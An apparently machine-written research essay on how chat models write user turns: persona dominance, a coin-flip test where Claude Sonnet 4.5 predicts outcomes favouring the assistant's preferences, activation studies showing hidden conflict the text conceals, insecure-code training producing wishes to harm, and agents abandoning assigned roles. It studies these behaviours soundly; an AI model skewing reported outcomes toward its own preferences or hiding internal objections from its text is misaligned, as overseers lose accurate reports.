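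The largest gains, on IFBench and GPQA Diamond, are the hardest to interpret, because each version of the model reacts to its own answers, and training changes those answers. According to the article *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, CollabLLM rewards an assistant for asking clarifying questions. A user turn that replies to such a question would count as a follow-up, even if the model were no better at anticipating users. The supervised version probably also makes more mistakes, which give the user more to correct.

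On HealthBench and Coval, by contrast, every version receives the same recorded conversation. The gains there are smaller after supervised fine-tuning and slightly larger after reinforcement learning, but both are much better evidence. They show that training the assistant's side also changed the user's side, but not that learning to collaborate was the cause. Training on five thousand ordinary multi-turn conversations might have produced similar gains by getting the model used to conversations that continue after an answer. Training a second copy of the model on such conversations would settle this, and other model families would need the same test.

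### What a model writes and what it encodes

Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their conclusion to behaviour. A model could represent a good deal about how a conversation might continue and still repeat the question, if its training never rewarded it for using that information after a user header. They accept this limit because they think a deployed model's output is what matters. But they first define interaction awareness in terms of what a model encodes, and a rate near zero cannot show that a model lacks it in that sense.

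Research on factual knowledge, summarised in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), provides a precedent. It found that a model's internal activations can rank the correct answer highest even though the model consistently fails to give it. Greedy decoding widens this gap between activations and output because it follows only the most probable choice at each step. Raising the temperature to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's follow-up rate on GSM8K from zero to 22%, so the model was already assigning follow-ups a fair probability when greedy decoding produced none.

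Researchers could look for this information without waiting for the model to write a follow-up. Let q be a question, a the assistant's answer and u a real person's reply to that answer. Let a′ be another answer to the same question, one to which u would not be a sensible reply. The quantity

log p(u | q, a, user header) − log p(u | q, a′, user header)

is positive if the model finds the reply more probable after the answer that prompted it. A consistently positive result would show that the model uses the answer when it predicts the user, even if its own first choice is to repeat the question. The replies would have to share few words with the answers, or copying could produce the same result.

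A model can also predict the user's reply within its own turn, without writing after a user header. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant based on Qwen3-8B to draft an answer, predict the user's reply and revise the draft if the prediction was unfavourable. The user saw neither the draft nor the prediction. The training target for each prediction was the reply a larger Qwen model gave to the draft while playing the user. The assistant reached 79.6% accuracy on a collaborative maths task, compared with 74.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the prediction target improved task scores in every comparison.

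Better anticipation can therefore improve the answers, at least with simulated users. If Zeng and colleagues' model still repeated the question after a user header, the probe would be failing to detect an ability the model has been shown to use. If the model's follow-up rate rose along with the accuracy of its predictions, we would have much better reason to treat the rate as a measure of anticipation.

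## Whether the assistant's character takes over the user's turn

When GLM-4.7 wrote as the user, it often planned a response, which is the assistant's job. Copying and unfinished text account for some of the odd user turns that models write. Others may occur because post-training changed more than the assistant's lines, so that the assistant's character also appears when the model writes as someone else.

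### Privilege and dominance

A *persona* is a set of traits that a model's text shows in certain contexts. These traits include vocabulary, style, opinions and what the writer seems to think it is. The user that a chat model predicts is also a persona, typically an adult human who asks questions, and often a software engineer. For instance, after a bare user header, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct asked for a Python program to generate passwords and listed the characters each password must contain.

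*Persona privilege* means that a model treats the assistant persona differently from other personas. *Persona dominance* is a stronger form, in which the model becomes better at playing the assistant than at playing comparable characters, and the assistant's traits spread into other text.

The assistant's character can have a privileged place in a model without taking over the user's turn. A model might be unusually hard to talk out of its assistant persona, or need only a header to play the assistant but a long description to play anyone else. Post-trained models also become much more certain of the next token when they write as the assistant. A model with all three features could still write a convincing user.

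Dominance, on the other hand, could affect user turns in several ways. The assistant's manner might overgeneralise, as if training had taught the model that all text is written this way, not just the assistant's. The generated user would then offer help or reason about how to answer. Or the model might lose its ability to write other characters, and the users it writes would become confused or incoherent. The assistant's aims could also shape a message that sounds human, so that events in it turn out the way the assistant would prefer.

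There are two main reasons to expect a chat model to somewhat favor the assistant's character. Post-training usually rewards only the assistant's tokens, and developers deliberately train models to stay in the assistant role when users try to draw them out of it. But we can't tell from these reasons how much the effect carries over to text after a user header.

The answer matters to people who study whether AI systems could have welfare. Anthropic's welfare evaluations take what Claude writes as the assistant to reflect the model's overall wellbeing. If the assistant is only one persona among several, the others might matter too, and the assistant's statements might not reflect their states. If the assistant's character strongly dominates the user's turn as well, it would be more reasonable to generalise from interviews with a few instances of Claude. Even then, an interview might never reveal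 anything unpleasant that happened while the model processed the user's turn.

### The user as another character

The rival view is that the user and the assistant are both characters whose lines the model predicts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the best-developed version of this view, in which a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and post-training then refines one of them, the assistant.

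In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like evidence about who the assistant is. Let x be a training prompt, y the assistant's reply and c a possible character for the assistant. Then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c),

so characters who would probably have written y become more likely. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why a model trained to write insecure code may go on to express a desire to harm people. Malicious characters are more likely than helpful ones to write such code unprompted. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear.

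On this account, the user should remain a separate character after training on the assistant's replies. Training can still change what kind of user the model predicts, because a reply is also evidence about the person it addresses. The Gemma model wrote female users after it was trained on answers suited to women. That changed the user, but it was not a takeover, which would require the user to acquire the assistant's own traits.

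Some evidence from inside models supports the idea of a shared cast. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted the patterns of internal activation that go with many characters. The main direction of variation among these patterns, the "assistant axis", measures how assistant-like the model's current persona is. Marks and colleagues stress that the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The assistant therefore appears to be built from characters the model already had. But it also lies at the extreme end of this direction, as one would expect if the model treated it differently from other characters.

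Evidence from text outside the chat format is also mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any role headers, it treated the request as a string inside a programming notebook and completed the notebook's metadata, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. The assistant's character can also be absent from the assistant's own turn. Claude Opus 4.5 once received a user message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and its reply continued a Python script.

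However, when plain text opened with instructions for causing serious harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject, even though nothing in the text required an assistant. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that post-trained models are purely predictive, but don't think such observations help much in deciding between the less extreme views.

A model might also do something between takeover and keeping the characters separate. It might process the conversation as a whole, much as a novelist can plan a scene without working out each character's thoughts independently. The same internal representations would then shape both the user's next message and the assistant's reply, so the two voices could share traits even if neither had spread into the other.

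### Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 as the user

In informal trials on two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, an experimenter used prefilled user turns to look for the assistant's traits.

Qwen 3 kept up a human voice fairly well. It wrote as a person with ordinary questions for a chatbot, and could imitate a child. In one opening, someone asked in broken English whether pip, a tool for installing Python packages, was on their machine. Qwen 3's continuation also dropped words, but it included a tidy list of three computers with their operating systems and Python versions. The experimenter thought the model made fewer typing errors than the openings contained, but wasn't sure.

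A clearer sign was that the style of Qwen 3's private reasoning appeared in user turns. Before it answers as the assistant, the model normally reasons between special tags, in sentences that begin with "Okay" or "Hmm". In these user turns, the user would make a request and then start thinking aloud about it in the same style, without the tags.

Openings that described a harmful plan tested the assistant's values rather than its manner. Qwen 3 continued these much more readily as the user than it would have as the assistant, though it sometimes softened the plan, for instance by having the user say they were only curious about the theory. Refusing to help with harm, the trait that developers train most heavily, therefore hardly appeared in the user's turn, while a habit of phrasing did. If the assistant's character had simply taken over, both should have appeared.

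The reasoning style has other possible sources. People write "Okay, I'm trying to figure out" in forum posts, and some developers now include worked reasoning in earlier stages of training. Giving a base version the same openings would show whether the style came from post-training. Another useful test would be to have the chat model continue a letter or forum post with no role headers. If "Hmm" and "Okay" appeared there too, the style would have spread to text in general, but if they appeared only after a user header, the model might just be failing to distinguish the two roles.

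Gemma 4 rarely produced a usable user turn. After the opening "I have a problem. I", it wrote "own" over and over. Without the final "I", it started a reasoning section and wrote an offer to help and a numbered list of requests for details. The experimenter suggests that Google's post-training was more intensive than Qwen's and that Gemma 4 had lost the ability to predict the user.

The switch to the assistant is partly reasonable, because "I have a problem." could be a complete message, and the assistant should speak after one. The mistake was to start the assistant's reply without first closing the user's turn. A model trained with assistant-only loss gets no direct practice in producing the token that closes a user's message, so it could make this mistake even if it had a good idea of what users write. A mismatch in the chat template could also cause either failure. A better test would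 use openings that break off mid-thought, with enough detail that the user clearly has more to say.

The trials came without counts, sampling settings or comparisons with base models, so they show what the two models can write after a user header, but not how often they write it. Shekkizhar and colleagues hardly ever saw Qwen3.5 plan a response in the user's turn. This doesn't contradict the Qwen 3 trials, because the user turns Qwen3.5 wrote mostly repeated the question, so other habits had little chance to appear.

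It would be fairly easy to count how many of a chat model's user turns contain a marker of the assistant, such as an offer of help. Using the same set of opening messages, one would compare that share with the share in the base model's user turns, and then with the share in forum posts written by the chat model. The opening messages should include some from people who write formally and make lists, because assistants aren't the only ones who write that way.

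### A coin that favours the assistant

Marks and colleagues devised a more precise test for the assistant's aims. A user tells the assistant that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it must do. Heads means calculating the probability that two dice total seven, and tails means writing a program to help cause mass harm. In the same message, the user says they are flipping the coin and that it "came up", and the model writes the next word.

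The assistant can't affect how a coin lands, so a good prediction of an honest user would be split about evenly between heads and tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The dice problem is among the tasks this model chooses most often when it has a choice, and the harmful program is among those it chooses least.

The test is easier to score than whole user turns because the outcome is one of two words, and nobody has to judge whether a message sounds like an assistant. The experimenter can also read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

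But the model could favour "heads" for reasons unrelated to the assistant's preferences. In ordinary writing "heads" may simply be the more common result. To separate the two influences, let b be the model's general bias towards "heads", measured in log-odds, and e the effect of preferring one task. If the two simply add up, then

log [P(heads) / P(tails)] = b + e when heads brings the preferred task, and

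log [P(heads) / P(tails)] = b − e when tails brings it.

In the published example, the left-hand side is log 88, or about 4.5, and that number alone isn't enough to separate bias from preference. With both versions, e is half the difference between them.

Marks and colleagues ran both versions. They combined five preferred tasks with five dispreferred ones and let each side of the coin stand for each kind of task, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 inputs. For each input they calculated

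P(preferred outcome) / [P(heads) + P(tails)],

which leaves out continuations that name neither side. In the example this gives 0.88 / 0.89, or about 99%. Over the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcomes it preferred. Its base model typically gave about 50%. The effect therefore isn't just a fondness for the word "heads", and it appeared during post-training.

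Other explanations need different comparisons:

| Rival explanation | Comparison that would test it | What Marks and colleagues ran |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours the word "heads" | Let tails bring the preferred task | This comparison, over 50 inputs |
| The model favours the task listed first | Reverse the order of the tasks but not the sides of the coin | No separate test reported |
| Coins in stories tend to spare the characters | Give the input to the base model, and let the coin decide a task for someone else | The base model only |
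| The model avoids text that leads to harm or a refusal | Pair a preferred task with a dull but harmless one | No separate result reported |

They don't specify the order of the tasks. If the task for heads always came first, swapping the tasks also swapped their positions, so a preference for the first position would cancel out along with the preference for "heads". If the preferred task always came first and only the coin labels changed, the position preference would not cancel out. The base model's even split makes an order effect from pre-training unlikely, but post-training could have created one.

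The base model's results also count against the explanation that the pattern comes from ordinary fiction. If coins in novels and forum stories usually saved people from terrible tasks, the base model should have learned this too. Post-training might still have trained the model to predict conversations that go smoothly for an assistant. One test would be to let the coin decide what a gardener or a bank clerk must do. If the preferred outcome remained just as likely, the model would be predicting pleasant events in general rather than events that suit the assistant.

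Avoidance of harmful text is probably the hardest explanation to rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already avoids dangerous instructions when no assistant is present, and "tails" leads to such material. A model that had learned to avoid it would write "heads" without having any broader preference between tasks. If the harmful program were replaced with a repetitive but harmless clerical job and the model's coin flips still favoured the dice problem, the case for spillover of the assistant's preferences would be much stronger. The 50 inputs can't substitute for this comparison, because they reuse the same ten tasks.

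Marks and colleagues offer three readings of the result and don't think it shows which is right. The underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own that mirror the assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer. Or the assistant's traits may have spread to every character the model writes, including the user.

Leakage explains the coin result less well than it explains the reasoning style in Qwen 3. A user who shared the assistant's preferences would hope for heads, but hoping doesn't change how a coin lands. The user would also have to misreport the result, or the model would have to confuse what a character wants with what happens. Neither is necessary if the model is writing a story that favours the assistant. To compare the two readings, one could have the user say before the flip that they hope the assistant gets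 the task it disfavours. Leakage should then have less effect, since the user has stated the opposite wish, while a story that favours the assistant should produce the same result as before.

The coin result also points in the opposite direction from the Qwen 3 trials, in which the user readily continued harmful plans, but the two experiments used different models and different tests. Companies that sell access to a model have more reason to train it heavily against misuse, so commercial models may well favor the assistant more than open-weight ones do. Running the coin test on an open-weight model and its base version would show how much of the contrast comes from the models.

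### What happens while the model reads

A model could also give the assistant priority in ways that don't show in the user's words. It might use the token positions in a user's message to prepare the assistant's reply. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to find out.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a technique called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, a model represents each position in the text as a vector h. The lens estimates how a small change in h would affect the model's later output, averaged over a thousand varied prompts. With J for that average effect and W for the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into scores for tokens, the readout is

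softmax(W · norm(J h)).

The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not it says them in the current conversation.

In one comparison, a user says they took Tylenol and writes "all my pain is gone" before asking for anything. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is standard, or 8,000, which is dangerous. At the word "is", the post-trained model's top words include "safe" and "safely" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. Its base model gives "pain", "now" and "feels" there for both doses.

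Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine prompts in which the user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both models during the assistant's reply. In the post-trained model, they also ranked high while the model was processing the user's message, more so than in the base model. The researchers suggest that post-training frees the positions in the user's message for the assistant's thoughts because the model no longer has to predict what the user will write next.

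This could help explain why some models write poor user turns. If the activations in a user's message mainly serve the coming reply, they may contain less information for continuing the message. But Gurnee and colleagues studied models that were reading user turns, not writing them. Activations can also contain both a safety assessment and a good prediction of the user's next word, and someone who has just described an overdose might well ask whether it was dangerous. Researchers could test whether the two findings are connected by suppressing the assistant's reaction words in the activations and checking whether the generated user turns become more humanlike.

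The assessment may not belong to the assistant. Post-training may have made the model more alert to dangerous doses wherever they appear. Putting the same sentence in a novel, without role headers, would test this. The prompts were also few and chosen to provoke a reaction, and the basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens. Earlier work that Gurnee and colleagues cite found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a third person, which fits the view that the assistant is one character among several.

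Two of their other experiments more directly address the difference between playing a character and being taken over by the assistant. When the system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, from a poet to a demon, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of the assistant's turn. These words did not often rank high when the prompt identified the assistant as Claude, and they never did in the base model on the same transcripts. So the post-trained model appears to represent these characters as departures from its usual one.

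In the other experiment, the researchers started Claude's reply with a choice that went against its stated preference. The word "BUT" then stood out in the activations, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the choice it had been given, and its text showed no sign of the conflict. A convincing user turn therefore doesn't rule out that the assistant's preferences are still active inside the model. When Qwen 3 continued a harmful plan as the user, its activations might also have contained an objection that didn't appear in the text.

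Researchers could apply the lens to generated user turns in the same way. If "fictional" also ranked high after a user header, that would suggest the model treats the user as a part the assistant plays. If it didn't, and the base model gave similar readouts, that would support the view that the user is a separate character.

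## What is measured when an assistant is told to act as a user

In instructed user simulation, the assistant is certainly playing a part, because a model told to act as a customer returning a kettle, for example, writes the customer's lines as assistant replies. Whether the assistant is also playing a part when a model writes after a user header is an open question.

Those lines reflect what the model expects users to be like, what the instruction asks for, and how the model has learned to write as an assistant. Suppose the simulated customer writes, "Hi! I'd like to return a kettle, please. My order number is 4471." We can't tell from the message alone whether the model expects customers to be polite and well prepared, was told to include the order number, or is writing as assistants do, politely and leaving nothing out.

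Experimenters can vary these influences separately, though never perfectly. They can reword the instruction, use a model with different training, or compare the model's lines with what real people write in the same situation.

### A model trained to be the user

Naous and colleagues changed the training, building UserLM-8b from the base version of Llama 3 8B and the WildChat conversations. They removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations, then had GPT-4o summarise in a sentence what each user wanted, without the details. The model learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when users end a conversation, because its target after the last assistant reply was a special end-of-conversation token.

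One study compared UserLM-8b with chat models whose prompts told them to act as a user, make occasional typos and spread information over several turns, without overdoing it. The figures for human users come from PRISM, a separate collection of real conversations.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Llama 3 8B chat version | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 81.3 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
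| Word overlap with the summary of the goal | 24.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the person did | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 0.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 63.3 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticking to the original goal | 78.1 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

In the test of staying in role, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, writing as the user, named one or two of the options 61% of the time. Assistants usually answer questions, so GPT-4o seems to have followed that habit instead of the instruction to act as a user. However, the test has no human baseline, and some people would also guess.

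Naous and colleagues point out that the detector mainly recognises the style of assistants. Scores near zero therefore mean that telling an assistant to write like a user hardly changed its style.

Naous and colleagues trained a second UserLM-8b on the same million or so examples, but started from the chat version of Llama 3. Its messages scored 56.5 on the detector, against 80.2 for the model that started from the base version. The earlier assistant training had left traces in the writing that extensive training as a user didn't remove. The model still stayed in the user's role just as well, scoring 95.5 against 94.0.

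### A more realistic user, or a less helpful one

Naous and colleagues then had the simulated users bring GPT-4o 65 tasks, each a maths word problem or a short Python program, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that testing with cooperative simulators misses weaknesses that appear with realistic users.

The results by type of task make this conclusion less secure:

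| Type of task | Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Assistant's score | 85% | 46% |
| Maths | Task information revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Programming | Assistant's score | 70% | 63% |
| Programming | Task information revealed | 79.1% | 76.6% |

Maths problems seem to have made up about three in ten of the tasks but account for roughly 70% of the drop. Every piece of information in them was necessary, but UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter on average, and no assistant can reliably solve a word problem with a number missing. In programming, where the two simulators revealed about the same amount of information, the gap was seven points. Real users leave things out too, but those who want the answer will usually supply the missing number once the assistant asks for it.

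Filters also shaped what UserLM-8b wrote. The researchers blocked the token that ends the conversation and discarded messages that repeated earlier ones, were shorter than three words, or were longer than 25. They set the upper limit because longer messages tended to give away the whole problem, so some of the gradual disclosure comes from the filter rather than from what the model learned about people. UserLM-8b also added its own requirements in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. One was that the function be named "rabbit", which may not help a program pass tests written for the original task.

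An assistant's score will fall if the simulated user becomes either more realistic or less competent. Telling which change caused the drop requires having people do the same tasks for comparison.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues made that comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The people were also following written instructions, so the study doesn't compare role-play with the behavior of customers who have a real need.

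The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the user and up to 77.8% when models did. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with UserLM-8b and the three other models specially trained for user simulation or humanlike behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to trouble following a complicated role, and UserLM-8b's behaviour supports this explanation. It gave 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. It also used words of certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

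To score behaviour, Zhou and colleagues take the model's value M on each measure and the human value H, and calculate

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A simulator scores 100 on a measure when its value equals the value for people. GPT-4o wrote messages of three words or fewer in 1.0% of its turns, while people did so in 29.0%, which gives a score of about 7. The *User-Sim Index* averages four groups of these scores with two other scores. One is for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other is for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. One batch of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0.

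UserLM-8b beat GPT-4o on all six of its makers' tests but lost to it here, so a simulator can write like a person and still play a particular customer badly. The tasks probably explain much of the reversal. Naous and colleagues gave their model one-sentence goals, while τ-bench supplies a detailed brief of facts and conditions, which is the kind of instruction assistants are trained to follow.

τ-bench counts a conversation as successful only if the database ends in exactly the expected state, but the participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to have succeeded. Part of the difference in success rates between 63.6% and 77.8% may therefore exist because people accepted another outcome or strayed from their brief, not because they were harder to serve. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation*, which used the retail tasks, an agent's success rate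 also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

### Predicting what one person writes next

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, tested simulators on ordinary chat. They gave nine chat models the first message and first reply from 2,000 English WildChat conversations, using 46 prompts, and asked them to predict what the person wrote next, if anything. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task on a sample. The study correlated the predictions with the real messages on 21 measures, including length, typing errors, grammar, meaning and politeness.

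The correlations were low, but human guessers did little better. They came closer than the models to the real messages in grammar but showed no clear advantage in vocabulary, meaning or style. Much of the models' failure is therefore due to the difficulty of predicting one stranger's next message.

Correlation also ignores constant differences. A simulator could be far too polite everywhere and still score perfectly if its politeness rose and fell with that of the real users. Zhou and colleagues' formula compares overall rates, so it doesn't measure whether the simulator is polite in the same cases as real users. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its turns on τ-bench and people did in 15.3%.

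The models were much worse at ending conversations. In 1,239 of the 2,000 conversations the person wrote nothing more, yet the models continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of actual endings a predictor catches with the share of its predicted endings that are right, ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. A coin toss would score 0.55, and the researchers scored 0.60. But a simulator that always ended the conversation would score about 0.77, so the score depends much more on how often a predictor ends the conversation than on whether it can tell when to.

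In a larger run on 100,000 conversations, the simulators did best with people who wrote politely, at length and with few typing errors, somewhat as a chat model does. More examples of a person's writing didn't help, even when the simulators had ten turns of the conversation. These results are consistent with simulators writing mostly in their own style and matching the people who happen to share it.

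### What instructions add

Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to try to improve the instruction. They told GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, and tested this on 50 tasks.

| Share of the customer's turns with | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 11% | 44% | 28% |
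| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| A change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| A long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Uncertainty was at about the human rate without the instruction and at twice that rate with it, so the excess comes from following the instruction. Politeness fell but stayed well above the human level. Dashes look like an assistant habit, since they were already far too common and became more so under a prompt about tone and frustration. Overall, the User-Sim Index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) reports the same kind of exaggeration with hand-written behavioural instructions, though the degree varied greatly. Without such instructions, the models matched real users' style only 6–8% of the time.

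Such a simulator's hesitancy mostly reflects the prompt rather than the model's view of customers. Ivey and colleagues found that the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model, and that simple prompts tended to do better than elaborate ones.

The model's picture of the user can also change with the conversation. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a short description leaves most of a person open, and that the model fills in the rest from the conversation. A model told to be a 30-year-old man may play a serious athlete when a health coach talks technically and someone less active when the coach keeps to generalities. If the less active man is happier with his coach, the reason may be that he is easier to please, not that the coach is better.

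To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the conversation could not have changed, such as race. With L for the description, A for which coach the user met and z for the possible answers, they calculate

½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|.

The result should be zero apart from sampling noise. Several major model families showed evidence of shifts. Adding details to the description reduced the shifts when the details were relevant to the experiment, but other details sometimes made them worse.

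### The case for base models

In the Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that much of this failure comes from telling an assistant to play a role, not from a limit of language models in general. Base models learn from the writing of a great many people and keep its variety, while post-training suppresses the ambiguity and breadth that real users show. Kang reports that base models predict human utterances better than their chat versions do and produce more diverse ones. To keep a base model in one character, Kang gives it a life story that a base model wrote.

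Kang also proposes pairing the two kinds of model. The base model writes N candidate messages for a conversation c, and a chat model picks the one it scores highest:

û = argmax s(u, c), over u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᴺ⁾ drawn from p_base(u | c).

Having the chat model choose among candidate messages should keep the human style and discard the nonsense. It could also reintroduce the assistant's preferences if the chat model rejects messages for being rude or vague. Comparing the chosen candidates with the rejected ones would show how much this happens.

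Other evidence on base models is mixed. UserLM-8b did better when it started from a base model, which supports Kang. But Ivey and colleagues tried the base versions of three of their models and found them better at ending conversations but no better, and sometimes worse, on style and other language features. They suggest this means post-training may not be a major obstacle. I give that result limited weight because they reused prompts that had worked best with chat models, and base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

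People who need realistic test users can choose between base and chat models on practical grounds, but a study of a chat model can use a base model only as a comparison.

### Agents that take their partner's role

Assistant habits also appear when the other party is a model. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 2,500 conversations between agents. Customer agents negotiated with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and the study included medical consultations for comparison. An agent *echoes* when it abandons its own role and takes on its partner's. In one hotel booking, the customer agent says, "I've saved that offer for you", and asks whether it can help with anything else.

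In the sales settings, echoing rates ran from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% whatever the prompt, even when reminded that the hotel's business was not its concern. Reasoning before replying lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%. Echoing typically began around the seventh or eighth turn. The most effective remedy, making each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply, cut the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested.

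The exact rates depend on the judge model. GPT-4o, the judge for the main results, flagged echoing in 28.0% of one sample of conversations, while GPT-4.1 flagged it in 46.2% of the same sample.

Customer agents echoed more often than sellers did. If echoing were only copying, as the name suggests, one would expect sellers to turn into customers about as often. A seller's job resembles an assistant's, since both answer enquiries, offer options and ask what else they can do. A customer agent that starts to sound like a hotel may therefore be falling back on its own training. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly suggest that training data may favour the business side of such exchanges. Pairing the customer agent with a curt seller that never writes like an assistant would help to separate the two explanations. The customer should become curt if it is copying, but should still offer to help if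 it is falling back on assistant habits.

### Claude talking to Claude

Customer agents are given a role, which they can fall out of. In the self-conversations that Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), two copies of the model had little or no role to play, so they had hardly any instructions to follow. Their conversations moved from philosophy to gratitude, and then to symbols with hardly any words. The researcher who ran them describes the last stage, in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, as something like spiritual bliss. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

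Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reports two further results from the card. When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the gratitude but before the bliss. The bliss stage may therefore be partly what two polite assistants write when they have finished their discussion but can't end the conversation. The bliss state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated evaluations that gave the model a specific task or role, so it doesn't require an open-ended prompt.

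Later models mostly discussed other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of experiments from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (about 46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). The figure for Opus 4 is surprisingly low, since nearly all of its conversations in the earlier experiments had discussed consciousness. The newer experiments used different opening instructions and sorted each conversation by topic, whereas the earlier account describes a path through several topics. Either difference could change the figure substantially.

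### Disposition or feedback

A recurring theme could mean that the model is drawn to the subject, or it could come from the loop, in which each copy reads a slightly biased message and writes a slightly more biased reply. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to a game of Chinese whispers with AI art, where repeated copying usually ends in caricature.

A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let x be how strongly a message leans towards the theme, a the share of that lean that carries over into the reply, and b the lean that the model adds by itself. Then

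xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b,

which settles at b / (1 − a) if a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.9, the conversation ends up ten times as far towards the theme as a single reply would go. The theme needs some lean to start from, but a very slight one is enough. A dramatic ending therefore says little about how strong the disposition is.

Feedback alone can't explain why Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 favoured different subjects, because both were talking to copies of themselves. Something in each model must have determined the subject. Ko and Geiping's finding that each model's conversations drifted to their own region supports this.

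Pairing two different models would help measure the rest. If the new partner adds no lean of its own but follows along just as readily, the first model's messages settle at b / (1 − a²), or about 5.3b in the example, roughly half as far as before. If the partner ignores the theme and keeps changing the subject, the first model's messages settle at b. A theme that persists with such a partner is good evidence of a disposition, but even a striking theme depends on mutual reinforcement if it appears only between copies.

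Researchers would need to run each model with a copy of itself and with several different partners, and vary which side speaks first. A single mixed pair would not be enough because the partner may share the lean, particularly if it comes from the same developer or learned from similar data. Researchers could come closest to measuring b directly by replacing the partner with recorded messages from people on unrelated subjects and counting how often the model still steers towards the theme.

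## Artefacts of the chat template

Chat software opens the assistant's turn automatically, but a person normally writes the user's. To make a model write the user's turn, an experimenter has to assemble the end of the prompt by hand, and one missing token there can change everything the model writes next. An effect of the formatting, such as a user who talks like an assistant, may then be mistaken for a finding about the model.

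Chat formats differ in what separates the role in the header from the message. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes the Qwen2.5 format, which uses a line break. In Harmony, the gpt-oss format that OpenAI (2025) documents, the separator is a special token, the message marker. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a format that also uses a line break but calls the assistant "model".

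| Model | Complete user header | What the software supplies before the assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Opening marker, "user", line break | Opening marker, "assistant", line break |
| gpt-oss | Opening marker, "user", message marker | Opening marker, "assistant" |
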